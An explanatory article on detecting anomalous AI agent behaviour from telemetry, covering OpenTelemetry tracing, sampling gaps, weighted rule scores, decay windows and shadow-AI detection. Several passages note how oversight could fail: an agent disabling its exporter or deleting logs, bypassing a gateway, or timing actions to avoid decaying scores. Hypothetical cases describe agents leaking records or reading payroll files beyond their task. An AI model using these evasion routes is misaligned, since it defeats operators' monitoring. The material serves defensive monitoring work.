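# Detecting anomalies in AI agent telemetry: weighted rules and statistical baselines

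## What counts as anomalous behaviour in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. It might search a customer database, read the record, draft a reply and send it, choosing each step based on the one before. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents, often without a person watching every step. Anomaly detection here means searching the records of what agents did for behaviour their operator doesn't expect, so that someone can investigate.

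A run is one execution of a task, from request to finish. During a run, the agent and the software around it emit telemetry, which records each tool call with its arguments, result and timing, along with errors and counts of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Tracing standards such as OpenTelemetry let an operator link the records of one run into a trace. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey 90 studies of such records and describe the records as semi-structured. The logging framework fixes the identifiers and the links between records, while the user's question, the retrieved documents and the model's messages are free text. A program can easily count the calls, but judging whether a call's text was appropriate is much harder.

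A detector is a program that reads telemetry and issues alerts, which are notices that an event or run needs attention. Detectors commonly use either weighted rules or a statistical baseline. A weighted rule set is a list of warning signs that someone wrote in advance, each worth a number of points. The detector adds up the points for the signs a run shows and issues an alert when the total reaches a threshold. A baseline is a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour, which the operator computes from past records. The detector issues an alert when a new value is too far from the average, often by three standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely values scatter. Wang and colleagues find a similar division in research on execution signals, where some detectors learn their criteria from earlier runs and others test for a pattern fixed beforehand, such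 as a cycle of repeated calls. An operator can use both methods. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends a separate baseline for each deployment, covering the mix of tools and the rate, arguments and cost of calls, together with thresholds for events such as a burst of destructive operations.

### Unusual, failed and harmful

*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), the standard survey of the older field, defines an anomaly as a pattern that does not fit a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. This definition does not require damage, but people install detectors because they are worried about damage, so in practice they use "anomalous" for three different properties. Behaviour is unusual if it is rare in the past records of the agent or of similar agents. It has failed if the run did not achieve what the user asked for. It is harmful if it injures someone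 or crosses a limit that the operator set, whether or not the agent completed the task.

A run can be unusual, unsuccessful or unsafe without being either of the other two. Suppose a support agent receives its first message in Welsh, calls a translation tool that it has used twice all year, and answers correctly. That run is only unusual. Now suppose the agent drops a digit from an order number, finds no order and closes the ticket. The run has failed, and the customer has to write again, but the failure isn't unusual if it happens several times a day. Finally, suppose a stranger poses as an account holder and asks for the delivery address on file. The agent makes one lookup, as it does in hundreds of other runs, and supplies the address. The run is unsafe because it gives a customer's address to a stranger, even though the agent answered the request and the telemetry looks normal.

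Failures can be too common to stand out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the company's policy allows the refund, two runs in five are wrong, and a detector that looks for rare events has no basis for flagging them.

One might still hope that unusual behaviour is at least a clue to failure. There is some evidence for this from Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, who ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks with simulated tools, 1,140 runs in all. Yagubyan compared the ten repeats in two ways:

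- Tool-sequence similarity takes a pair of runs, counts the edits that turn one list of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. The average was 0.87.
- Argument consistency is the proportion of argument values that two runs share at the same step. The average was 0.69.

Runs were correct 90.2% of the time when tool-sequence similarity was 0.90 or higher, and 61.2% of the time when it was lower. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness. So an agent that picks different tools each time is more worrying than one that only words its search differently, which is probably fine.

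Yagubyan's scoring counts a run as correct only if the agent called all the required tools, so the scoring itself creates part of the link between tool choice and success. The comparison is also between sets of repeated runs, so it indicates that agents fail more often at tasks where their choice of tools varies from run to run. It doesn't show that when one run in ten uses different tools, that run is the one that failed.

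Research on detectors does not always separate failure, harm and novelty. Of the nine anomaly-detection studies that Wang and colleagues compare, two target execution failures, five target safety risks and two target both. *Skynet* (2026) goes furthest in merging the three properties. Its detector learns only from harmless runs and applies a single decision rule to attacks, the agent's own failures and previously unseen anomalies. The paper reports high recall on three public benchmarks, with fewer than 1% of harmless runs flagged. This may be a good way to catch anomalies, but an analyst still has to establish whether a flagged run failed, did harm or was merely new.

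### Single values, contexts and sequences

Anomalies also differ in how much of the record a detector needs to find them. Chandola and colleagues distinguish point, contextual and collective anomalies, or more plainly, single-value, context-dependent and sequence anomalies.

A single-value anomaly is one measurement that is unusual compared with the rest, such as a card payment far above the cardholder's normal range. For an agent, it could be a run that uses four million tokens when the agent's runs rarely exceed two hundred thousand.

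A context-dependent anomaly is a value that is normal in one setting and abnormal in another. Chandola and colleagues imagine a shopper who spends $100 a week, except at Christmas, when the weekly bill reaches $1,000. A $1,000 bill for a week in July would be an anomaly. For agents, the most useful context is often the task. Forty file reads are routine in a run that summarises an archive of contracts but odd in a run that resets a password. A detector can use this context only if the telemetry includes the type of task.

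A sequence anomaly is a group of events that are abnormal together, even if each event is ordinary. The survey's example is a computer log in which a buffer overflow (a way of breaking into a program), a remote login and a file transfer together make up a typical attack. Similarly, an agent might widen an access permission, run a query and then narrow the permission again. Each of these calls may occur daily, so counting calls will not detect the sequence.

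Chandola and colleagues observe that most research had focused on single-value anomalies, while the interesting anomalies in most applications were of the more complex types.

### Four counts and four measures

Judging a detector takes a set of runs for which somebody has already established the truth. Suppose an operator has reviewed 1,000 runs and found that 20 were harmful or failed. The other 980 were neither, and "harmless" is shorthand for them. A detector that has processed the same runs gives these invented counts:

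| | Harmful or failed | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful or failed (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of those runs that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80%). A false positive is an alert on behaviour that needed no action, and the false-positive rate is the share of successful, harmless runs that the detector flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (16 of 65, or about 25%).

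People regularly confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of alerts are false. In this table, three in four alerts are false, because there are so many harmless runs that even a small share of them outnumbers the real problems.

The "No alert" row takes the most work to fill in. An analyst who investigates all 65 alerts can work out the precision, but recall depends on the four bad runs among the 935 that raised no alert, and finding those means reviewing runs that nobody had a reason to open. Chandola and colleagues note that accurate labels are often prohibitively expensive, and that a representative set of abnormal examples is harder to get than a set of normal ones. Many detectors produce a score and leave the cutoff to the operator, so the counts describe a detector at one threshold. Raising the threshold moves some runs, both good and bad, from the top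 row to the second.

### From users to agents

Both kinds of detector descend from systems that monitored people. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, set out the main ideas in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that anyone who breaks into a computer or misuses it will use it abnormally, and that the audit records will show this. Those records listed each action, who took it, the file or program involved, the time, and the resources used. The system used them to build statistical profiles of each user's normal activity. One of the tests Denning proposed flagged any value more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. The model combined these profiles with rules, though the rules did not yet assign weighted points. Each rule consisted of a condition and an action to take when a record met it, such as updating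 a profile or reporting a suspected intrusion.

Companies later bought the same combination as a product. The research firm Gartner published a market guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014 (Veriato, *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*). In 2015 it coined a wider term, "user and entity behavior analytics", to include servers, routers and other devices (IBM, *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*). By 2018, the typical product combined statistical models and machine learning with rules, and gave each user or situation a risk score, usually from 0 to 100, according to *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018). The guide also describes the limits of these products. A system that learns only what is normal can flag abnormal behaviour but can't tell whether it is bad, so an analyst has to interpret it. A user who misbehaves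 from the first day of profiling will look normal. System administrators and developers are hard to fit with a baseline because their work is irregular.

Office workers keep regular hours, so a login at three in the morning is worth checking. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* points out that an agent may legitimately work around the clock and contact dozens of services within seconds, so the operator has to ask what is unusual for that particular agent. The author is a field security officer at Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, and the article offers no measurements, though these points hardly need them. The steadiness of an agent's own behaviour does need measuring, because a baseline is of little use if that behaviour is erratic.

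Token counts may be a poor signal of anomalies because they vary widely even when an agent repeats the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed by a factor of 30. The problem that used the most tokens averaged about seven million more than the one that used the fewest, and the problems with the highest use also varied most between runs. Grouping tasks by apparent difficulty would help only a little, because experts' estimates of difficulty correlated weakly with cost (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

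Repeated runs also vary widely on other tests and with newer models. *TokenCast* (2026) ran 48 tasks from four benchmarks eight or sixteen times each with the newer GPT-5.4 and found a wide spread in all four benchmarks. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports "wildly different footprints" from ten runs of the same prompt on the same code, and warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

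Still, some of the variation is informative. Bai and colleagues found that runs using more tokens on the same problem contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, and that accuracy stopped rising beyond moderate token use. A very high token count is therefore some evidence of wasted effort. Yagubyan's results suggest that the order in which an agent calls tools varies less than the arguments it passes to them. Those arguments were also more consistent when the instructions were clear, scoring 0.72 on well-specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones. A customer-support agent's tasks are probably closer to the ambiguous ones, because its instructions come from whoever writes in.

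### Five cases

We can compare different detectors on the same behaviour using a hypothetical customer-support agent. Its operator counts the agent's tool calls in the busiest hour of each day, and these counts have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. Each count covers every run in that hour, so it describes a day's work rather than any single run.

- **Case A: the retry loop.** A call fails and the agent repeats it over and over. The busiest hour contains 300 calls.
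- **Case B: the emailed record.** The agent sends one customer's record to an unknown address outside the company. The busiest hour contains 41 calls.
- **Case C: the growing copies.** The agent copies more customer records than it needs, and the excess grows. Calls in the busiest hour rise by 5 each day.
- **Case D: the quarter-end surge.** More customers than usual write in at the end of the quarter and the agent deals with their requests properly. The busiest hour contains 90 calls, all of them harmless.
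- **Case E: the payroll files.** The agent has always held a tool that can open payroll files and has never used it. Now it uses the tool to read them. The busiest hour contains 42 calls.

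## How is agent telemetry collected, and what does it miss?

The key event in case B, the emailed record, is one tool call. Suppose the support agent has one tool that finds customers and another that sends email. The language model can't send anything itself, so it writes text that names the email tool and supplies a recipient, a subject and a body as arguments. The framework, the program that runs the agent, reads this text and calls the email function.

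Extra code around that call, known as instrumentation, records the time, runs the function, then records the time again along with any error. This produces a span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. Each span also holds the identifiers of its trace and of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. An exporter then sends batches of finished spans to a database, where a detector can read them.

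OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind the tracing standard, publishes a common vocabulary for these spans, its semantic conventions for generative AI. In the example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the spans of a run form a tree. A top span called `invoke_agent` covers the whole run. Beneath it are a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The run in case B might produce the following tree, with invented timings and token counts and with arrows marking the child spans:

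| Span | Duration | Attributes |
|---|---:|---|
| `invoke_agent support` | 7.4 s | agent name and version, conversation ID, 7,700 tokens in, 310 out |
| → `chat` | 1.8 s | model, 2,100 tokens in, 60 out, stopped to call a tool |
| → `execute_tool find_customer` | 0.4 s | tool name, call ID |
| → `chat` | 2.9 s | model, 2,700 tokens in, 190 out, stopped to call a tool |
| → `execute_tool send_email` | 0.6 s | tool name, call ID |
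| → `chat` | 1.5 s | model, 2,900 tokens in, 60 out, finished |

The recipient's address is missing because the conventions leave it out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and requires an error type if the call failed. The call's arguments and result are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if the operator switches them on. With the default settings, the email in case B leaves the same kind of record as a receipt sent to the right customer.

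OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes default attributes that matter when building a baseline: the agent's version (where available), the model that the application requested, and the model that generated the response. If the agent's behaviour changes on the same day as its version, the new version is a likely explanation.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI (GenAI) telemetry are still changing. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. The move came with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions, and OpenTelemetry confirms it in *Moved*, a notice on the old page. As of 21 August, the new repository had "Development" status and no official release. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every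 version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells maintainers of older instrumentation to keep emitting the old format unless the user opts in to the new one. Two agents in the same company can therefore record the same action differently, and a rule that looks for a retired name stops matching without raising an error.

Token counts can shift in the same way. Under the conventions, input counts should include cached tokens, meaning text that the provider has already processed and stored. If a library starts following this guidance after an update, the agent's reported token use may jump even though its behavior has not changed.

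### Three places to record

An operator can record an agent's activity in its framework, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system. In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging systems by where each one records, what it keeps and how it captures the data. Most of them record inside the framework. A smaller group intercepts activity at a boundary outside it, and Wang and colleagues cite only two that combine information from inside and outside the framework.

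Instrumentation inside the agent framework has the most context. It can record the model's messages, tool names and arguments, the links between steps, and the agent's plan if the framework exposes one. It misses whatever happens outside the functions it wraps. If an agent runs a script through a command-line tool, the span can record the command but not which files the script opened. A tool in the company's own code may get no span until a developer adds one by hand.

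Each framework also needs its own instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work as finding suitable places to attach the code, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This takes so much engineering time that OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

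Whether an agent could tamper with these records depends on its tools. A support agent that can only find customers and send email has no obvious way to reach its own telemetry. A coding agent with a command line might be able to stop the exporter, change its configuration or delete a local log, because the agent often has the same privileges as the software that collects the telemetry. According to OpenTelemetry, an ordinary editor setting turns on telemetry in VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant. An agent with permission to edit that setting could presumably turn telemetry off.

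A gateway is a separate program that relays the agent's requests to models and tools. For the email in case B, it can record the arguments, destination, outcome and time without relying on the framework to report them. Boyu Wang points out that a gateway does not capture planning, retrieval or tool work that stays inside the application, or any call that takes another route. It may also be unable to match a request to its run unless the agent's software passes along the trace identifier. OpenTelemetry has conventions for passing it over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

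If the gateway runs on another machine under its own credentials, the agent can't rewrite the gateway's stored records. But the agent can still avoid being recorded by bypassing the gateway. For email, the operator can prevent this by keeping the mail service's password at the gateway and blocking the agent's other network routes.

A recorder in the operating system can observe a process whatever framework it uses. On Linux, such recorders often use eBPF, which runs small, checked programs in the kernel (the core of the operating system) when a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, attaches eBPF probes to the kernel and to the interface that encrypts network traffic, so it can monitor both the agent's exchanges with the model and their effects on the computer. General-purpose tools are also starting to use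 eBPF. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF recorder, which captures request rates, errors, delays and traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code.

An operating-system recorder would log the files that the script in the earlier example opened, but its records contain little about the task. They might show that a process read a file and sent 40 kilobytes to a mail server, and leave an analyst to work out which run and which customer were involved. When work happens on someone else's server, the recorder logs only the connection to it. An agent with ordinary user rights normally can't remove the recorder's probes, but one with administrator rights could.

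Recording events at two points lets the operator check for omissions. If the gateway relayed an email but the framework has no matching span, either the instrumentation is incomplete or something interfered with it. Cryptographic signatures make later edits to a record detectable, but they don't reveal an event that was never recorded.

Wang and colleagues find that agent logs commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but less often the agent's reasoning or the permissions that applied to an action. They conclude that a log can be detailed about what an agent did and less complete about why, or under what permissions. In case E, the log could contain the payroll call with all its arguments and results, and the analyst would still need to find out whether someone gave the support agent that tool on purpose or forgot to remove it. Some systems try to supply the missing reasons afterwards.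 Watson, for example, reconstructs the agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, which gives an analyst an idea to follow up but is weak evidence of what the agent was responding to.

### Content, metadata and sampling

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out content by default because instructions, messages and outputs are often large and sensitive. The project notes that storing them can raise costs, conflict with regulations or require different access rights from ordinary operating data. Operators can choose to attach content to the spans, which suits test environments and other settings where volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. They can also store content in a separate system and put a reference on the span, which the project recommends in production when volume or sensitivity is a concern.

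Each of a support agent's emails may contain a customer's name, address and order history. Storing every email body to catch leaks like case B creates a second copy of that personal data in a system designed for engineers to read. That copy may be a greater privacy risk than the occasional misdirected email.

As a compromise that keeps most of the value for a detector, the operator's code can record the recipient's domain, the size of the message and whether the agent has written to this address before each time the email tool runs. To make the last check without storing readable addresses, the code can keep a keyed hash of each one, a scrambled value that is always the same for a given address but that an outsider can't recompute without a secret key. The conventions for tool spans have no attribute for an email recipient, so the operator has to define one. An analyst who later needs the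 email's contents will have to find them somewhere else.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported its entry into force in July 2026. An agent that answers questions about orders would usually fall outside the high-risk category. For most high-risk systems, the Act specifies the purposes the logs must serve but not their format, so it doesn't settle whether to log content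 or metadata.

Sampling creates another gap, because an operator with millions of runs may store only some of the traces, often deciding at random at the start of each run whether to keep its trace. If the operator keeps 10% of traces, there is a 90% chance that the one recording the single email in case B is discarded before any detector can check it. If the same kind of leak happened in separate runs, it would take 22 leaks to have a 90% chance of storing at least one, since 0.9^22 is just under 0.1.

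Random sampling also distorts what looks normal. If the agent has emailed a business partner ten times, each in a separate run, there is a 35% chance that none of those emails is in the sample. The eleventh would then look like an email to a stranger. If the retry loop in case A happens within a single run, there is a 90% chance that none of its calls appear in the stored traces. In the other 10% of cases they all appear, and a program that multiplies the sampled count by ten will greatly overestimate the total.

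A sampler can instead wait until each run ends and keep the slow or failed ones. That would help with case A, but the leak in case B and the payroll reads in case E may be quick and free of errors, so the sampler would tend to discard them. It is safer to update the counts and the list of known recipients as each call happens, before any sampling, and to sample only the detailed traces. OpenTelemetry's separate metrics for token use and model call duration can do part of this. Its conventions also let a program save content to outside storage even if the sampler discards the span.

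### From a trace to numbers

Before a detector can score a run, a program has to reduce the run's trace to a few numbers. For the leak in case B, these are three model calls, two tool calls, two distinct tools, no repeats, no errors, 8,010 tokens and 7.4 seconds. A run that emailed a receipt to the right customer could produce the same numbers. The two runs differ in how many recipients the agent has never written to before, which is 1 for the leak and 0 for a receipt to a known customer.

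Small errors in this step can distort the later analysis. The top span already contains the total for the three model calls, so a program that adds up the tokens on every span counts them twice and reports 16,020. It may also count a tool call twice if both the framework and the MCP library record it.

| Number | How to obtain it | Cases it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per hour | count the tool spans that start in the hour | A, and C as the days pass; also D, which is harmless |
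| Distinct tools, first uses | list the tool names and compare with the agent's history | E |
| Repeats | count successive calls with the same tool and arguments | A |
| Tokens | add the model calls' input and output tokens | A, if each retry goes through the model |
| Duration | subtract the top span's start from its end | A, if the loop stays in one run |
| Errors | count the spans with an error type | A, if the tool reports the failure as an error |
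| New recipients | compare each address with earlier ones | B |
| Records copied | add up the records in each tool result | C |

Case A shows up in five of the eight rows, more than any other case, which is a reason not to judge a detector by how well it finds loops. Case B depends on one number from an argument that the default telemetry omits. The number of records copied would show case C much more clearly than the number of calls, but getting it again requires either the tool's result or a custom attribute. The payroll reads in case E are easier to detect, because the telemetry usually includes the tool's name even without content, and the operator only has to keep a list of the tools the agent has used before.

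Dividing the number of calls by the number of runs helps separate case D from case A. The quarter-end surge brings more runs, so total calls rise while calls per run stay about the same. In a retry loop, calls per run rise too. This works only if the operator counts runs the same way every day, and what counts as a run isn't always obvious. A customer who writes three times about one order might produce one run or three.

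Error counts also miss failures that tools return as normal results. If an agent drops a digit from an order number, the lookup may return "no such order" without raising an error, and the agent can then close the ticket with no error in its trace. Counts of repeated calls can instead flag normal work when the telemetry holds only metadata. Looking up forty customers once each produces the same list of tool names as trying one lookup forty times, and only the arguments, or hashes of them, distinguish the two.

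An operator with several frameworks has to translate their records into one format before comparing any of these numbers. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, most systems do this with fixed mappings, which must be updated for each new format. FOAP, a prototype in the survey, uses a language model for part of the translation while the agents are running. It handles changing formats better, but its success rate fell as the events became more varied, and more complex events took longer to process. Wang and colleagues also warn that records in the same format may still differ in meaning. For instance, two frameworks might both report "one tool call" when one of them has counted three automatic retries as a single call.

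### Agents that send no telemetry

An employee who installs a coding assistant, or writes a short script that calls a model, may create an agent that the company has never instrumented, so there is no trace to score. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find such unapproved agents from the evidence they leave on Windows computers.

An agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so do other programs. A code editor with a built-in terminal may be connected to an update server while a developer runs commands in it, and installing a software package produces the same pattern. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A rule that considers only processes and connections can't tell an agent from its twin, however carefully someone tunes it.

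Their program, Agent Detector, therefore tries to identify the remote service. Its catalogue contains 39 tools and 184 address entries for language-model services. It matches a connection to a service through Windows' record of recent internet name lookups (the DNS cache) or through address ranges that belong to one provider. One of its rules flags a process as a probable agent if it communicates with a model and has started a command line, either directly or through another process. The program also checks installed software, records of what the computer has run before, and configuration files, which can reveal an agent that isn't running. It scans once an hour, never reads content and blocks nothing. When it finds an agent, it shows a notice that the user must acknowledge.

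For the controlled test, Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times on one workstation. They compared Agent Detector with two purely behavioural rules, which flagged every behavioural twin. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in a majority of runs, and a scan took about 154 milliseconds. Canale and Soulis wrote both the detector and the test agents, and they say the test is too small to rank detectors. It is still good evidence for their narrower point, because the twins show how the behavioural rules go wrong.

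Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. Many providers share a content-delivery network whose servers also carry unrelated websites, so the IP address alone does not identify the provider. Agent Detector can attribute such a connection only while the DNS cache still holds the provider's name, which lasts one to five minutes. An agent that worked intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would find that agent at least once about 96% of the time, but an agent that runs on a fixed schedule could fall between scans every day. The program also missed very short-lived agents, agents that reached a model through an undeclared relay, and agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment within Windows. The probable-agent rule can also miss an agent that edits files or makes web requests inside its own process, because that agent never starts a command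 line.

Telemetry from an approved agent can also stop. A broken exporter and an idle agent both result in zero recorded calls, so the instrumentation should send a regular signal even when the agent is idle, and the operator should investigate a missing signal as a fault.

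## How does a weighted rule set score a run?

A weighted rule set reduces an agent's telemetry to a single score, the sum of the points for the rules that the record meets:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where wᵢ is the number of points for rule i, and xᵢ is 1 if the record meets that rule and 0 if it doesn't. The detector issues an alert when S is at least T, the threshold.

Suppose the support agent's operator writes four rules and sets the threshold at 60 points:

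| Rule | Points |
|---|---:|
| The agent writes to a new address outside the company | 40 |
| A message contains a customer's record | 30 |
| The agent makes more than 100 calls in an hour | 30 |
| The agent repeats the same call more than 20 times | 30 |

The rule about 100 calls covers every run in the hour, so this detector scores an hour of the agent's work at a time. A detector that scores single runs does the same sum on each run's record. The five cases come out as follows:

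| Case | Rules met | Score | Alert? | Verdict |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| A: retry loop | over 100 calls, repeated call | 60 | yes | right |
| B: emailed record | new address, customer record | 70 | yes | right |
| C: growing copies | over 100 calls, after day 12 | 30 | no | miss |
| D: quarter-end surge | none | 0 | no | right |
| E: payroll files | none | 0 | no | miss |

In case C, the busiest hour starts at 40 calls and grows by 5 a day, so it reaches 100 on day 12 and passes the limit on day 13. The score then stays at 30 no matter how many records the agent copies, because no other rule covers copying. Case E scores 0 because nobody wrote a rule about payroll files.

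Case B scores 70 only if the operator has added the recipient and some check of the message's content to the telemetry. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, it would score 0. The same two rules would fire if a customer wrote from a new email address to ask for a copy of her own record. An analyst would then have to find out whether the agent had checked who she was.

No rule reaches 60 points alone and any two reach it together, so this set alerts whenever a record meets at least two of the four rules. The extra 10 points that bring a new address to 40 don't change which records trigger an alert, and they only matter if the analyst sorts alerts by score.

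### A precedent from web security

Web application firewalls, which check requests on their way to a website, have long used this kind of scoring. Many run the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), an open-source set of rules for recognising attacks. According to LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week Traditional vs. Anomaly Scoring Detection Modes*, one reason to add up scores instead of blocking at the first match is that a single low-severity match may not justify blocking a request, but several together could.

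According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each matching rule adds 5 points if its severity is critical, 4 if it is error, 3 if it is warning and 2 if it is notice. The firewall decides whether to block a request only after all the rules have run, by comparing the total with a threshold. The default threshold for incoming requests is 5, so a single critical match is enough to block one, while less severe matches have to add up to 5, such as a warning plus a notice.

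The totals depend heavily on how many rules cover an attack. More than 50 CRS rules concern SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web request, so a real attack of this kind can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack that only one rule covers will score 5, even though it may be just as dangerous and the match just as certain.

This is why OWASP CRS warns against raising the threshold above 5, except temporarily while reducing false positives. It criticises Cloudflare, which sells a firewall with the same rules, for setting a much higher default. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, and at the default of 40 a request needs eight critical matches before the firewall acts. Cloudflare has some reason for this, since it warns in its documentation that file uploads may trigger the rule set even at 25. But the attack that only one rule covers would pass at all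 three settings.

An operator who writes ten rules about leaked data and one about payroll files will get the same imbalance. Leaks will score high, and the payroll rule will need enough points to trigger an alert on its own.

### Windows, decay and caps

The score depends on which hits the detector adds together. If the agent in case B writes to the unknown address at 10:55 and sends the record at 11:05, a detector that resets its total at the start of each hour gives 40 points to one hour and 30 to the next, and issues no alert. A sliding window that always covers the last 60 minutes would add both hits, for a total of 70 points, and trigger an alert.

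Longer windows connect events that are further apart, but they also connect unrelated events. One run might write to a new supplier while another sends a customer a copy of her own record, for a total of 70 points, even though both actions are harmless. Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, documents several windows to use together. One alert requires 100 points within 24 hours. Another requires events from three different data sources within 3 days, and a third requires signs of several attack tactics within 7 days. The longer windows require variety instead of a larger total, which seems sensible because a busy machine will collect many points in a week.

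Decay reduces old points gradually, instead of dropping them all at once as a window does. Suppose points lose half their value every 24 hours. If the agent writes to the unknown address on Monday and sends the record a day later, the points for the write have fallen to 20, so the score is 20 + 30 = 50, which is below the threshold. Decay therefore reduces false alerts from unrelated events, but it also makes it easier to avoid an alert by waiting between actions.

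Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinHarness*, try to deal with this in a rule-based monitor for finance agents. One part of the monitor scores the user's messages between 0 and 1. At each new message, it multiplies the old score by 0.7 and keeps the higher of that result and the new message's score. A weak signal of 0.30 falls to 0.21 after one quiet message, below the 0.25 at which the monitor starts to warn the agent. But if the user cites an invented approval code, claims to be in a fake test mode or refers to something that doesn't exist, the score stops decaying for the rest of the session.

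The monitor also adds up the risk scores of the agent's last five steps. If the sum exceeds 1.0, it sends the next decision to a more capable LLM judge (a language model that reads the record and gives a verdict). In one example attack, every step scores only 0.22, but the fifth brings the total to 1.10. Counting steps instead of minutes probably suits agents, because their pace varies so much. In Jia and colleagues' main test, the full monitor reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, but this result includes the effect of the LLM judges, so we can't tell from it how much the rules and weights contributed.

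Decay is easy to get wrong. ModSecurity, the firewall engine that commonly runs CRS, can lower stored scores over time. *ModSecurity and the Case of the Never Decreasing Variables*, on the vendor site Loadbalancer.org, describes a flaw in how version 2 does this. The engine keeps only one timestamp per record, so two scores in the same record can behave unexpectedly if they are meant to decay at different rates.

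In the formula above, each rule counts at most once per window, however often it fires. Some systems count every hit and need a cap. The email filter SpamAssassin, for example, lets a rule score several times up to a maximum. A user's bug report, Apache SpamAssassin's *maxhits is not always honored for body rules*, describes two nearly identical rules about very long web addresses, each worth 0.3 points per hit with a cap of 8 hits. Together they pushed one message just over the spam limit. Capping each rule separately doesn't help much when rules are near-duplicates, since this pair could contribute 4.8 points even with both caps working, and the filter's default limit is 5.

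Repeated alerts are a related problem, because a behaviour that continues will keep exceeding the same threshold. *RATION* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, multiplies a behavioural threshold by 1.5 each time it interrupts the agent, which spares legitimate heavy users constant interruptions. If an operator applied this to the call limit in case C, the first notice would come on day 13, the second on day 23, when calls exceed 150, and the third on day 38, when they exceed 225. Notices about an agent whose excess grows steadily would therefore come further and further apart.

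Some acts should always cause an alert. The simplest method is to give the rule for such an act at least as many points as the alert threshold. But if other rules can subtract points, evidence of good behaviour could cancel out a forbidden act, so a separate override is safer. *RATION* blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the allowed list, without reference to a score. *NEXUS* (2026) combines rules with a statistical risk score based on nine features of the agent's plan, such as its length and whether it deletes anything. If the plan breaks two critical rules, the statistical score can't change the outcome. If it breaks exactly one, the score decides only between blocking the plan and asking for confirmation.

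### Where the weights come from

People set most weights by judgement. Jia and colleagues say theirs are severity estimates set by hand. One of their formulas gives 0.4 to the type of action the user requests, 0.3 to the amount of money and 0.3 to the riskiness of the product. The numbers reflect an order of seriousness, with reading lowest, then recommending, then writing, but nobody has evidence that 0.4 is better than 0.35.

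It may not matter much. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared expert judgement with two kinds of weighted sum. One gave every variable the same weight, and the other used weights that a regression had fitted to past data. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, and those for fitted weights come from data that the regression had not used:

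| Outcome | Experts or student judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

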